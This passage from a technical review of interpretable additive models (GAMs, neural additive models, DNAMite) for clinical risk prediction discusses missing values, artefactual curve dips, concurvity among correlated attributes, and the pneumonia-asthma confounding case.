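The paper also proposes a test for whether values are missing purely by chance. The analyst gives missing values their own code, such as −5 for bilirubin, and checks that code's contribution. If the values were missing by chance, patients without them should be average, so the contribution should be close to zero. For bilirubin, it differed significantly from zero. In simulations where missing values did depend on other attributes, the test detected this 89% to 91% of the time, while Little's test, an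 established alternative, always did. The new test's main advantage is that readers can see the result on the plot.

### The dips at 175, 200 and 225

Agarwal and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both attribute the dips in the blood pressure curve to doctors' treatment decisions. In their explanation, risk rises with blood pressure up to the level at which doctors start a more aggressive treatment. Just above that level, most patients get the treatment, which lowers their recorded risk. Chang and colleagues found the dips in the curves from the boosting machine and XGBoost, but the curves from the spline and the fused lasso were too smooth or too flat to show them.

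This explanation is plausible but much less certain than the one for 332, where the cause is visible in the data. Neither study checked whether treatment changes at these pressures, and guidelines for dangerously high blood pressure more often use 180 or 220 as a cut-off. MIMIC-II includes medication records, so researchers could compare how often patients just below and just above 175 received drugs to lower their blood pressure.

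Chang and colleagues' simulations give another reason for caution. They generated artificial deaths from a smooth blood pressure curve and fitted the tree models to them, and the fitted curves still had an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. So trees can produce features at two of the three pressures even when the true curve has none. The neural additive model also has the dips, so they aren't purely a product of trees, but that model was fitted to the same patients and could have picked up the same chance variation. The best check would be to look for the dips in patients from another hospital.

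Even if the dips are real, they reflect how doctors treated the patients, since a pressure of 201 is no healthier than 199. The dips could help predict deaths in the same hospital under the same routines, and a curve without them would be slightly wrong for that purpose. A smooth rise would be closer to the truth about what high blood pressure does to the body. Similarly, the jagged curve at the ratio of 332 matches the records but makes no sense as physiology. Smoothing it gives a medically reasonable shape but hides a fault in the data that affects nearby predictions.

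### Measuring which curves are right

Chang and colleagues called a model's ability to reproduce the patterns in its data "data fidelity" and measured it in two ways. For the first, they trained each algorithm on five random halves of the training data, averaged the predictions, and calculated the error of the average. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so the remaining error comes from unpredictable outcomes, which are the same for every algorithm, and from shapes that the algorithm can't produce. Across ten datasets, the restricted XGBoost did best, followed by the fused lasso and then the splines and the boosting machine, which were close together.

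This measure uses only predictions, so it can't detect an effect that appears on the wrong curve, which can happen when attributes are correlated. The second measure compares each estimated curve with the true one. To know the true curves, Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' attributes but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones generated from a GAM they had fitted earlier. They then added up, for every patient, how far each estimated curve was from the true one.

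The results depended heavily on which GAM had generated the outcomes. Splines recovered a spline model's curves well and stepped curves badly, and the fused lasso did the reverse. Chang and colleagues therefore generated outcomes from five kinds of GAM and reported each algorithm's worst result. They scored the algorithms on each simulated dataset from 0 for the least accurate to 100 for the most accurate.

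| Algorithm | Worst score, MIMIC-II | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, one split per tree | 73.9 | 52.2 |
| Splines | 72.7 | 35.1 |
| Fused lasso | 62.9 | 53.8 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| Logistic regression, straight lines | 0 | 20.3 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based GAMs are the most trustworthy. The simulations on MIMIC-II don't support this for the boosting machine, which recovered the curves less well than splines. Splines have a low average largely because they scored 0 on a dataset about customers leaving a telephone company and 3.6 on one about pneumonia. The final recommendation rests on a sum of six rankings, one of which is for the ability to show anomalies such as the dips at 332 and 175. The blood pressure dips therefore count in favour of trees, even though nobody has confirmed their cause.

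Chang and colleagues provide stronger evidence against judging curves by a model's accuracy. Across 30 simulated datasets, they compared each algorithm's rank for AUC with its rank for recovering the true curves. The two ranks differed most for splines, especially when the true curves had jumps. Someone who chose the spline model for its good AUC would have trusted curves that were further from the truth than another model's.

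The way an algorithm selects attributes can also mislead a reader. One version of the boosting machine adds trees to each attribute in turn, while the other always adds the next tree to the attribute that reduces the error most. Their AUCs on MIMIC-II are 0.834 and 0.833. The second version tends to capture the effects of weak attributes through stronger, related ones, leaving the weak attributes' curves nearly flat. A flat curve from this version is therefore poor evidence that an attribute doesn't matter, especially for a condition that only a few patients have, since ignoring it barely changes the overall score.

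### Trees or smooth curves

Trees have an advantage for a first look at a new dataset because they need few choices from the analyst, and a jump at a suspicious value can reveal a data fault that nobody had noticed. Chen and colleagues say that earlier users of the pneumonia records had missed the problem with heart rate.

Claims that trees also predict better than splines need more care, because much of the evidence comes from one spline package. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models on small datasets with numerical outcomes. The boosting machine did better than the Python spline package PyGAM, with an average rank of 2.3 against 4.7, when both used the same four interactions. But plain linear regression also ranked above PyGAM, at 4.3. A poor spline fit probably explains this result,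 as well as the one in the partial response network study, where splines did worse than logistic regression.

Chang and colleagues used PyGAM too, partly because the R package mgcv was unstable on two of their ten datasets. In a comparison on MIMIC-III in *dnamite*, the age curve from mgcv closely resembled those from the boosting machine and a neural additive model. The mgcv curve was only slightly smoother, and the model's AUC was slightly lower. PyGAM's age curve was unreadable, although its AUC was only marginally worse than the others. Some of the apparent weakness of splines may therefore come from one package or its settings.

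The main argument for smooth curves is that most bodily processes change gradually. A model with a jump at 175 gives noticeably different risks to patients at 174 and 176, although a second reading could easily reverse their order. Smoothing also uses neighbouring data to estimate risk where data are sparse, which matters most in small studies. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the kind of small dataset for which statisticians usually choose splines.

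Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the shapes from boosting machines and similar models are too irregular for anyone to check against medical knowledge. He replaces them with 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley over two attributes. On a diabetes survey of 70,692 people, this model had an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.829 for the boosting machine without interactions. Koike concludes from such results that simple shapes can match ordinary GAMs. However, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825 on the same survey, so curves barely improve prediction on these data. A doctor would also find the straight lines of logistic regression easier to check than 15 hills and valleys.

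A sensible analyst might use both kinds of model. If a jagged curve has a sharp feature that the smooth one lacks, the analyst would look at the patients with those values. If the feature comes from filled-in values, the analyst can repair the data and keep the smooth curve.

### Adjustable smoothing

In 2024, Van Ness, Block and Udell introduced DNAMite, the model behind the software package *dnamite*, which lets the analyst set the smoothness of a neural additive model's curves. It works in three steps:

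1. The software sorts each attribute's values into bins with roughly equal numbers of patients, by default no more than 32. Missing values get a bin of their own.
2. Each bin has a list of numbers that training adjusts. The software adds up the lists of a patient's bin and its neighbours, giving a bin d steps away the weight e^(−d²/2φ).
3. A small network turns the resulting list into the attribute's contribution.

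The setting φ controls how smooth the curve is. If φ is 1, a patient's own bin has a weight of 1, the bins next to it 0.61 and the ones after that 0.14, so neighbouring bins have similar contributions. With a larger φ, the weights fall more slowly and the curve is smoother. Without this mixing, each bin's contribution is estimated separately and the curve is jagged.

With 32 equal bins, DNAMite gives everyone in the top 3% of an attribute the same contribution. It would therefore give all very high bilirubin values one level and couldn't show a dip near 35, which is probably an advantage because so few patients have values near 35.

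Van Ness and colleagues tested DNAMite on simulated patients with four known curves, from a plain sine wave to a broken curve with several jumps. DNAMite's estimates were closest to the truth for all four. An ordinary neural additive model's curves were too smooth, and ExU units made this worse, although Agarwal and colleagues had designed them to do the opposite. The test compared DNAMite only with other neural models, so it doesn't show whether DNAMite recovers curves better than trees or splines do. The simulated attributes were also independent, unlike those of real patients.

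In the same simulation, DNAMite predicted about equally well with and without smoothing, although the curves without it were much too jagged. Accuracy therefore helps little in choosing φ, and Van Ness and colleagues advise analysts to set it according to how smooth they want the curves to be. The number of bumps on the plot is then partly the analyst's decision, whereas penalized-spline software estimates the smoothness from the data.

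The separate bin for missing values removes the problem at 332, because nobody has to fill the gaps. Van Ness and Udell demonstrate this in *dnamite* on 36,639 MIMIC-III patients. Those without a recorded respiratory rate had a much lower risk of dying in hospital, presumably because staff monitor the sickest patients most closely. Respiratory rate ranked first in importance when the ranking included the effect of missing values, and fourth when it included only recorded values.

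Respiratory rate may rank first partly by accident. About 17% of patients had no recorded respiratory rate, and almost exactly the same share had no recorded heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen saturation. These are probably mostly the same patients. If so, the model could have assigned their lower risk to the missing-value bin of any of these attributes without changing its predictions much.

### Curves for the time until an event

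Van Ness and colleagues originally designed DNAMite to predict when an event happens. It gives each attribute a separate curve for each of several time points. For example, the height of the five-year curve for body mass index (BMI) is BMI's contribution to the log-odds of developing heart failure within five years. In a Cox model, the standard method for time-to-event data, an attribute by contrast multiplies the momentary risk by the same factor at all times.

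Many patients leave the records before anyone knows whether they would have become ill. DNAMite compensates by giving extra weight to those who remain. If half of all patients are still under observation after five years, each patient known to be healthy at that point counts twice. This works if leaving is unrelated to a patient's attributes. In hospital records the two are often related, since young and healthy people may stop coming. The software also offers a version in which the weights depend on the attributes.

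The largest medical test with a new diagnosis as its outcome used 265,818 records from a hospital network, in which 2.6% of patients developed heart failure. These are the AUCs, averaged over time points, with their standard deviations over five runs:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cox model, straight lines | 0.827 ± 0.004 |
| DyS, an earlier neural additive model | 0.829 ± 0.008 |
| DNAMite | 0.841 ± 0.002 |
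| SATransformer, an unrestricted network | 0.843 ± 0.005 |

DNAMite performed almost as well as the unrestricted network and clearly outperformed straight lines. The comparison doesn't include a Cox model with splines, which might have closed much of the gap. DNAMite can also include interactions, so its curves may not explain its whole advantage. Both DNAMite and CoxNAM, a neural additive version of the Cox model, were well calibrated at five years.

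The gain from using curves instead of straight lines varied widely between datasets. For predicting deaths among 574,819 people waiting for a kidney transplant, the AUC was 0.779 with DNAMite and 0.692 with the Cox model. In a blood test study of 7,874 people, the Cox model did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.954 against 0.950 for DNAMite.

DNAMite's five-year BMI curve for heart failure rises and falls in several places, while the curves from DyS and CoxNAM are much smoother. Van Ness and colleagues call those two too smooth, but nobody knows the true curve for real patients. A rough calculation indicates how much detail the data can support. About 6,900 people developed heart failure, or around 215 per bin, so the log-odds in each bin have a standard error of at least 0.07. Two neighbouring bins would have to differ by about 0.2 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The error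 bands on DNAMite's plots come from five models whose training patients largely overlap, so they probably understate this uncertainty.

They also argue that their curves are easier to use than CoxNAM's, which show the momentary risk and in their view have no simple clinical interpretation. That seems overstated, since doctors regularly read hazard ratios in medical journals. A more practical benefit is that the curves can differ between time points. For the MIMIC-III patients, the curves in *dnamite* kept much the same shape at different times, but their heights changed. The most important attribute for death within seven days was code status, which records how much emergency treatment a patient should receive. The variation in red blood cell size mattered relatively more for death within a year. Like the arterial line in the surgical data, code status partly reflects how ill doctors already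 think the patient is.

*ADHAM* (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) also predicts survival from one curve per attribute, but the weight of each curve depends on the kind of patient. For seriously ill hospital patients, survival was best at temperatures of 36 to 37.5 °C and heart rates of 60 to 100, and it fell with age. The curves are trained separately to keep correlated attributes from distorting one another. Each curve therefore also includes risk from related attributes, as it does when an age network is trained on its own.

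### When the curve becomes a band

In Xiong and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC-II, their own neural additive experts scored highest among the models with one plot per attribute, at 0.847. This model has several curves for each attribute and mixes them in proportions that depend on the patient's other attributes. Suppose two age curves give +0.2 and +1.0 for an 80-year-old. Age then contributes +0.4 for a patient whose proportions are 75% and 25%, and +0.8 for another 80-year-old with the reverse proportions. The plot shows a band from +0.2 to +1.0 at that age.

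A penalty pulls the curves for each attribute together, and if it is heavy enough, the band narrows to a single line and the model becomes an ordinary GAM. Xiong and colleagues tried the full range of penalties on house prices. The typical error was 0.451 with a light penalty and 0.582 when the model was fully additive, compared with 0.572 for an ordinary neural additive model. The improvement with the light penalty came entirely from letting one attribute's contribution depend on the others.

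The same is probably true of the intensive care patients, since a boosting machine with pairwise surfaces scored 0.848. Xiong and colleagues see an advantage in needing only one plot per attribute and no surfaces. But for an 80-year-old, the age plot gives a doctor a range, and the patient's place in that range depends on the 16 other attributes.

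## Correlated attributes: a simulation with two defensible answers

Models with almost the same accuracy gave different curves on the intensive care records. Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem in simulated data, where they knew the formula behind the outcome. They took the simulation from *Feature selection algorithms in generalized additive models under concurvity* (Kovács, 2022), which compares ten methods for choosing attributes.

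### Seven attributes, three of them in the formula

The attributes X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The other four depend on them, each with a little noise (a standard deviation of 0.05):

X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + noise

X₅ = X₃² + noise

X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + noise

X₇ = X₁X₂ + noise

The outcome is a number, with more noise (a standard deviation of 0.5):

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

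Only X₁, X₅ and X₆ appear in the last formula. But X₅ is almost the square of X₃, so X₅³ is almost X₃⁶. For example, if X₃ is 0.9, X₅ is about 0.81, so X₅³ and X₃⁶ are both about 0.53.

Zhang and colleagues fitted neural additive models to three sets of attributes, with five random seeds each. The error is the root mean squared error on test data:

| Attributes in the model | Test error | Standard deviation over five runs |
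|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 | 0.0096 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.5281 | 0.0123 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.5387 | 0.0092 |

The noise alone accounts for an error of about 0.5. The set with X₃ in place of X₅ does worse than the true set by 0.0106, or 2%. If the runs were independent, that is about one and a half standard errors, so five runs are too few to distinguish the two sets. Most of the gap probably comes from imperfect training. With perfectly fitted curves, the substitution would lose only the noise in X₅, raising the error from 0.5 to 0.5025. A difference that small would need about 1,600 test cases to reach two standard errors. Someone who chose the set with the lowest error would have kept all seven attributes.

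In the true model, the curve for X₅ is a cube, which reaches 0.12 at about X₅ = 0.5. In the other model, the curve for X₃ is close to a sixth power, which stays flat for longer and reaches 0.12 only at about X₃ = 0.7. A reader would conclude from the first plot that X₅ matters from the middle of its range, and from the second that X₃ matters near the top.

The second reader may be right. If the formulas described causes, raising X₃ would raise the outcome, because X₃ determines X₅. But the increase would be larger than the curve shows. With X₂ at 0.5, raising X₃ from 0.5 to 1 lifts the curve by 0.98, while the outcome would rise by about 2.2 because X₄, and therefore X₆, would also rise.

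Kovács found the same ambiguity with spline GAMs on 1,000 simulated cases. The three true attributes explained 85.3% of the variation in the test data, all seven explained 85.0%, and X₁ to X₅, without X₆, explained 85.3%.

### Why centring isn't enough

Centring stops an analyst from moving a constant from one curve to another, but concurvity allows a different exchange. Suppose that some function h of the first attribute nearly equals a function g of the second for the patients in the data. Then, for any number Δ,

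f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + Δh(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δg(x₂)]

Centring the curves doesn't single out one version, because h and g can both average zero, in which case every version is centred. In the simulation, X₅³ and X₃⁶ correspond to h and g. Conversely, *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) cites a 1989 proof by Buja and colleagues that the components of a standard penalized additive model are unique when there is no concurvity.

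As an invented clinical example, take two blood tests of kidney function, in standardized units, and two models that add up their contributions to the log-odds:

| Patient | Test 1 | Test 2 | Model A: 0.5 × test 1 + 0.5 × test 2 | Model B: 1.5 × test 1 − 0.5 × test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.05 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four lines are centred, and the two models' predictions differ by at most 0.1. Yet a high result on test 2 raises the risk in Model A and lowers it in Model B.

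The choice of model matters for a patient whose two test results differ. If test 1 is 1 and test 2 is −1, the contributions add up to 0 in Model A and 2 in Model B. With a constant of −2.2, her predicted risk is 10% in Model A and 45% in Model B. Checking the models against the original data would not show which is right unless the data included such patients.

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, put a limit on how far a curve can go wrong. They consider a numerical outcome that really is a sum of two effects. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of one input can have with any function of the other. Then

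mean squared error of a curve ≤ (mean squared error of the predictions, without noise) / (1 − ρ²)

When ρ is 0.9, the curve's error can be 5.3 times the prediction error. For X₃ and X₅ in the simulation, ρ is at least 0.986, which raises that ratio to at least 36. Adding patients reduces the prediction error, but when ρ is exactly 1, no amount of data can separate the effects. Flexible networks can also reproduce one another's outputs on the training patients even when the attributes are unrelated, but more data can fix this.

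In their experiment with brain scans, they resampled the training data so that age was strongly linked to heavy drinking, then tested a scan-only network on a group without that link. Its AUC was about 0.62, compared with about 0.70 after training without the link. Adding age as an input to a jointly trained network was not enough to separate the two effects.

Interactions add another ambiguity, even when the attributes are unrelated. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, give this example:

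x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The same model can be written as x₁ + x₁x₂, where the curve for x₁ rises, or as −x₁ + x₁(x₂ + 2), where it falls. Requiring every surface to average zero along each of its attributes removes this ambiguity. If x₂ averages zero, x₁(x₂ + 2) averages 2x₁ over x₂, so 2x₁ has to move into the curve, changing it from −x₁ to x₁. This requirement determines how to divide one fitted model into curves and surfaces, but not which of several equally good models to fit.

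### A penalty on correlated curves

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, tried to remove concurvity during training. For every pair of attributes, the software calculates the correlation between their contributions across the patients and drops the sign. The average over all pairs is R, which lies between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

prediction error + λR

To choose λ, they trained models at 50 values of λ, with ten random starts for each, and plotted the validation error against R. The analyst looks for the point where a stronger penalty begins to reduce accuracy substantially.

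In the simplest test, the outcome equalled the first of two attributes. When the attributes were independent, the penalty changed almost nothing. When they had a correlation of 0.9, it usually led the network to rely on the first. When they were identical, the network relied on one or the other, depending on its random start.

On California house prices, the penalty lowered R from about 0.2 to 0.05. It also shrank the contributions of population and number of households, which were large and mostly cancelled out without it, and the importance of each attribute varied less between 60 random starts. But the test error rose by 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64, which is a substantial loss of accuracy in exchange for tidier curves. The penalty also lowered R on three hospital datasets with little loss of accuracy, but the true curves are unknown, so this can't show that the new ones were closer to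 the truth.

Siems and colleagues also ran Kovács's simulation, with 10,000 cases. The penalty reduced the explained variation from 80.8% to 79.3%. These are the importances in the best-fitting models, measured by the average size of each centred contribution:

| Attribute | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ (in the formula) | 0.129 | 0.132 |
| X₅ (in the formula) | 0.043 | 0.088 |
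| X₆ (in the formula) | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| X₂ | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| X₃ | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| X₄ | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| X₇ | 0.004 | 0.006 |

They conclude that the penalty correctly identified the three predictive attributes. It did rank those three highest, and X₄'s importance fell almost to zero. But X₂, which isn't in the formula, became more important than before, and almost as important as X₅.

A low R is also the wrong goal when related attributes both matter. If Model A correctly described the kidney tests, its two contributions would have a correlation of almost 1, and the penalty would push training away from the correct model. As Pfeuffer and colleagues point out, methods that decorrelate effects no longer estimate each attribute's direct effect.

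### Uncorrelated but still dependent

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on a case where it fails. Two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

When neural additive models were fitted with increasingly strong penalties, the curves became less and less correlated. But one attribute's contribution still depended nonlinearly on the other's, so a reader still couldn't tell what each attribute added. Siems and colleagues had noticed such a dependence in their plots for identical attributes.

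A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two attributes are identical in every patient, and the true total effect is simply their common value:

| Value of both attributes | First curve | Second curve | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| −2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The correlation between the two curves is exactly zero, so R is zero, and the predictions are perfect. But both curves zigzag, while the true effect is a straight line. Swapping the two curves gives another perfect score. Siems and colleagues prove that uncorrelated curves can't cancel each other out completely, but this doesn't make the curves unique.

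Zhang and colleagues suggest penalties that also detect nonlinear dependence. These would rule out the zigzags, but when attributes are identical, the choice of which one to keep would still be arbitrary.

### What repeated fits and bands can reveal

An analyst can detect little of this from accuracy and has to compare the curves themselves. In simulations in *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013), the accuracy of most methods hardly changed as concurvity increased.

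Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, propose a measure for comparing a model before and after retraining. It is the squared difference between the old and new contributions, averaged over people and summed over the attributes and any surfaces. For the kidney tests, the measure is 1.41 between Model A and Model B, while the mean squared change in the predictions is only 0.007.

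They tried the measure on car insurance data, including a set of 163,212 policyholders. There, straight-line models had the most stable curves and spline GAMs the least stable, mainly because the GAMs' vehicle-age curve was unstable for the few very old cars. People whose contributions barely moved kept nearly the same predictions, but large movements could cancel out and leave a prediction unchanged. Starting each retraining from the old model's predictions halved the movement of the boosting machine's curves in eight of nine tests, and usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This is convenient for an insurer, but it keeps the new curves near the old ones even if the old ones were wrong.

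Repeating the training from new random starts shows how much the curves depend on the start. The analyst should plot every run, because an average can hide two groups of runs and match neither. In the house price models with the penalty, for example, longitude was important in some runs and latitude in others.

To draw a bootstrap band, the analyst refits the model to resampled patients and marks the range that contains, say, 95% of the curves at each value. The band shows how much a curve could vary with the sample of patients. But separate bands don't show that two curves move together. Both kidney tests could have bands wide enough to include a flat line, and a doctor might conclude that neither matters, even though risk clearly rises when both are high. Bands can also be too narrow. If a penalty on large coefficients splits the effect equally between the tests in every resample, both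 curves will look precise. Kovács adds that concurvity can bias a GAM's variance estimates downwards.

*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) combines two kinds of uncertainty in one interval. Within each network, it treats the last layer as an ordinary regression and calculates the uncertainty in its weights. It then adds the variation between networks. The calculation within each network treats the earlier layers as fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty in their weights.

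A more direct approach is to describe all the models that fit almost equally well, known as the Rashomon set. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) defines it as every model whose loss, including penalties for complexity, is below a chosen limit. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows that the coefficients in the set form an ellipsoid for additive regression with squared error.

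Suppose Model A is the best fit for the three kidney patients and the analyst also accepts models whose mean squared error is up to 0.01 higher. The slope for test 2 can then range from about −0.9 to 1.9, but the two slopes always add up to between about 0.86 and 1.14. Every accepted model therefore predicts higher risk when both tests rise by the same amount, but some predict lower risk when only test 2 rises. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several such models instead of one, which seems right, although the analyst still has to choose how much extra error to accept.

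### When every fit shares the same mistake

None of these methods can detect an error that all the fits share. If X₅ were missing from the simulated data, every model would fit a curve for X₃ that resembles a sixth power. The same curve would appear in fits to a thousand bootstrap samples and across the whole Rashomon set. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that when a model omits an attribute, the part of its effect that can be predicted from the other attributes is attributed to them. Collecting more patients narrows the band but leaves it in the wrong place.

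Agreement between different methods is better evidence, but different methods can share assumptions too. Di Cecco found that boosted trees and several kinds of neural network gave matching curves for house prices wherever there were plenty of data, and concluded that the data determine the curves. But Di Cecco conceded that for closely related attributes, such as average rooms and bedrooms, the agreement partly reflects a shared tendency towards smooth curves.

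### Checks for a team with several measures of one condition

A clinical team should start with the formulas behind its own attributes. Mean arterial pressure is often just (systolic + 2 × diastolic)/3, so a model with all three pressures has perfect concurvity. Body mass index is less obvious:

log(BMI) = log(weight) − 2 log(height)

Curves can be logarithmic, so weight, height and BMI together also have perfect concurvity, even though height and BMI are hardly correlated in adults. At least one attribute in each group has to be removed.

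For the rest, the team should check how well all the other attributes together reproduce each curve. Standard GAM software reports this as indices between 0 and 1, and Kovács treats anything above 0.5 as redundant. Checking only pairs of attributes isn't enough. In his simulation, two methods that did so left out X₆, and the explained variation fell to 47.9% and 76.9%.

The team can then refit the model with each measure left out in turn. If accuracy doesn't drop, it can keep the measure that is most reliable, cheapest or available in other hospitals, but it should label the curve to show what it now represents. Without test 2, the slope for test 1 would be about 1 instead of 0.5, because the curve would represent kidney function in general.

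If the team keeps several measures, it should show doctors the measures' combined contribution, as with the blood pressure entries in the surgical model. In the kidney example, that total hardly depends on which model the team picked, except for patients whose measures conflict. The team should identify those patients and compare their risks across the equally good models. When the risks are as far apart as 10% and 45%, repeating the blood tests is more useful than choosing between the models.

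## Pneumonia and asthma: when a correct curve gives the wrong advice

A curve can match the data, look the same in every refit and still harm patients if doctors act on it. The best-known example is a model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was in the hospital records, but sending people with asthma home because of it could have killed some of them.

### The network that stayed on the shelf

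In the 1990s, a group based mainly in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults. All had been inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and about 11% died. Experts chose 46 attributes, ranging from age and existing diseases to blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

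For each model, they took the patients with the lowest predicted risk and counted how many had died. Under every model, fewer than 1.5% of the lowest-risk 30% had died. For group sizes from 10% to 60% of the patients, the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. The neural network and logistic regression both had some of the lowest rates.

Cooper and colleagues called the network's opacity a weakness, because it was hard to see what the network had learned or to correct it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, gives the story of why doctors never used the network. Caruana had worked on the original comparison. One of the eight methods learned if-then rules, and on one of the project's datasets it produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule doesn't appear in the 1997 paper or in *The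 Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), where Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues describe the rule-learning method.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the team was sure that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it for asthma, but the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought of, perhaps for pregnant women, so they decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression.

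This decision probably sacrificed less accuracy than Caruana and colleagues' figures suggest. They give AUCs of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. These match the figures in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues' *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a study of 2,287 other patients. Its models predicted a broader outcome, which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.829 there after training on 800 patients, but only 0.774 after training on 1,601. Because more data shouldn't make a model worse, the researchers suspected their procedure for selecting attributes, which had kept 102 of them. On the original 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

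### The same patients, twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on those 14,199 patients with a GAM made of small decision trees, keeping the original split into training and test data. A second version added ten pairwise interaction terms.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
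| GAM with ten surfaces | 0.858 |

The logistic regression split each continuous attribute into ranges defined by medical experts, such as 73 to 75 for age, so its effect curves were stepped. When the researchers gave the GAM with surfaces the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of the GAM's lead over logistic regression came from its finer curves. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but according to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the readable additive model was as accurate on these data as the best of the old networks.

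Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model to the same records and found that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues say that the original team hadn't recognised the last two patterns. They suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care.

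The newer label, "history of chest pain", may mislead a doctor looking for an explanation, because it suggests heart disease. The attribute appears in the 1997 list as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause. Such pain might bring people to hospital sooner, or it might be more common in less dangerous kinds of pneumonia.

### How good care becomes low risk

Caruana and colleagues explain the asthma pattern by the care these patients received. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. These invented figures show how this can happen:

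| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death with ordinary care | 20% | 10% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 6% | 3% |
| Share who get intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded deaths | 7.4% | 9.3% |

The first figure in the last row is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20%, and the second is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 10%. Asthma doubles the risk under either kind of care, yet in the records, patients with asthma die at a lower rate than patients without it.

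A model that predicts a 7.4% risk for patients with asthma is perfectly calibrated, and its curve matches the data. But if a hospital uses it to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the patients with asthma go home, where their risk is probably at least 20%, while the others stay in the hospital.

The original researchers, Cooper and colleagues, knew that their data had this limitation. They state that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. All their patients were inpatients, and they considered it unethical to choose at random who should go home.

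The 2005 study did include patients treated at home, but the problem remained. At the cut-off the researchers examined, following the network's predictions would have meant sending home 394 of the 686 test patients. Only five of those 394 had a bad outcome, but 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues assumed they would have done equally well, and so estimated that the network could save almost $1.5 billion a year.

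Intensive care is a plausible explanation for the asthma pattern, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many patients received it. The pattern could also arise if doctors admit people with asthma as a precaution while their pneumonia is still mild, because the asthma patients in hospital would then be less ill on average than the others. Researchers could compare how ill the two groups were on arrival and how many went to intensive care. Under either explanation, deaths among hospital patients don't show how risky it would be to treat people with asthma at home.

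### Who would notice

Logistic regression has the same fault. In the invented example, the log-odds of death are −2.53 with asthma and −2.28 without, so the coefficient for asthma is −0.25. A GAM or a neural network fitted to the same data would give the same difference. Caruana and colleagues confirm that the original logistic regression also had a negative coefficient for asthma.

For a yes-or-no attribute like asthma, a plot gives a reader no more information than the coefficient does. Both are easier to check than a network, but the team could have checked the network too, by switching each disease on and off and comparing the predictions. Researchers extract curves for a partial response network in much the same way. Switching one disease at a time could still miss a pattern that affects only patients with a particular combination of attributes.

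Readers can spot the fault in a plot only if the effect goes the opposite way from what they expect. Suppose that 50% of the patients with asthma had received intensive care instead of 90%. Their recorded mortality would be 13%, compared with 9.3% for the others, and the coefficient would be +0.38, less than half of the +0.81 effect under ordinary care. A doctor would probably still approve the plot, because it shows asthma raising the risk. A monotone constraint wouldn't correct the estimate, because the effect already has the right sign.

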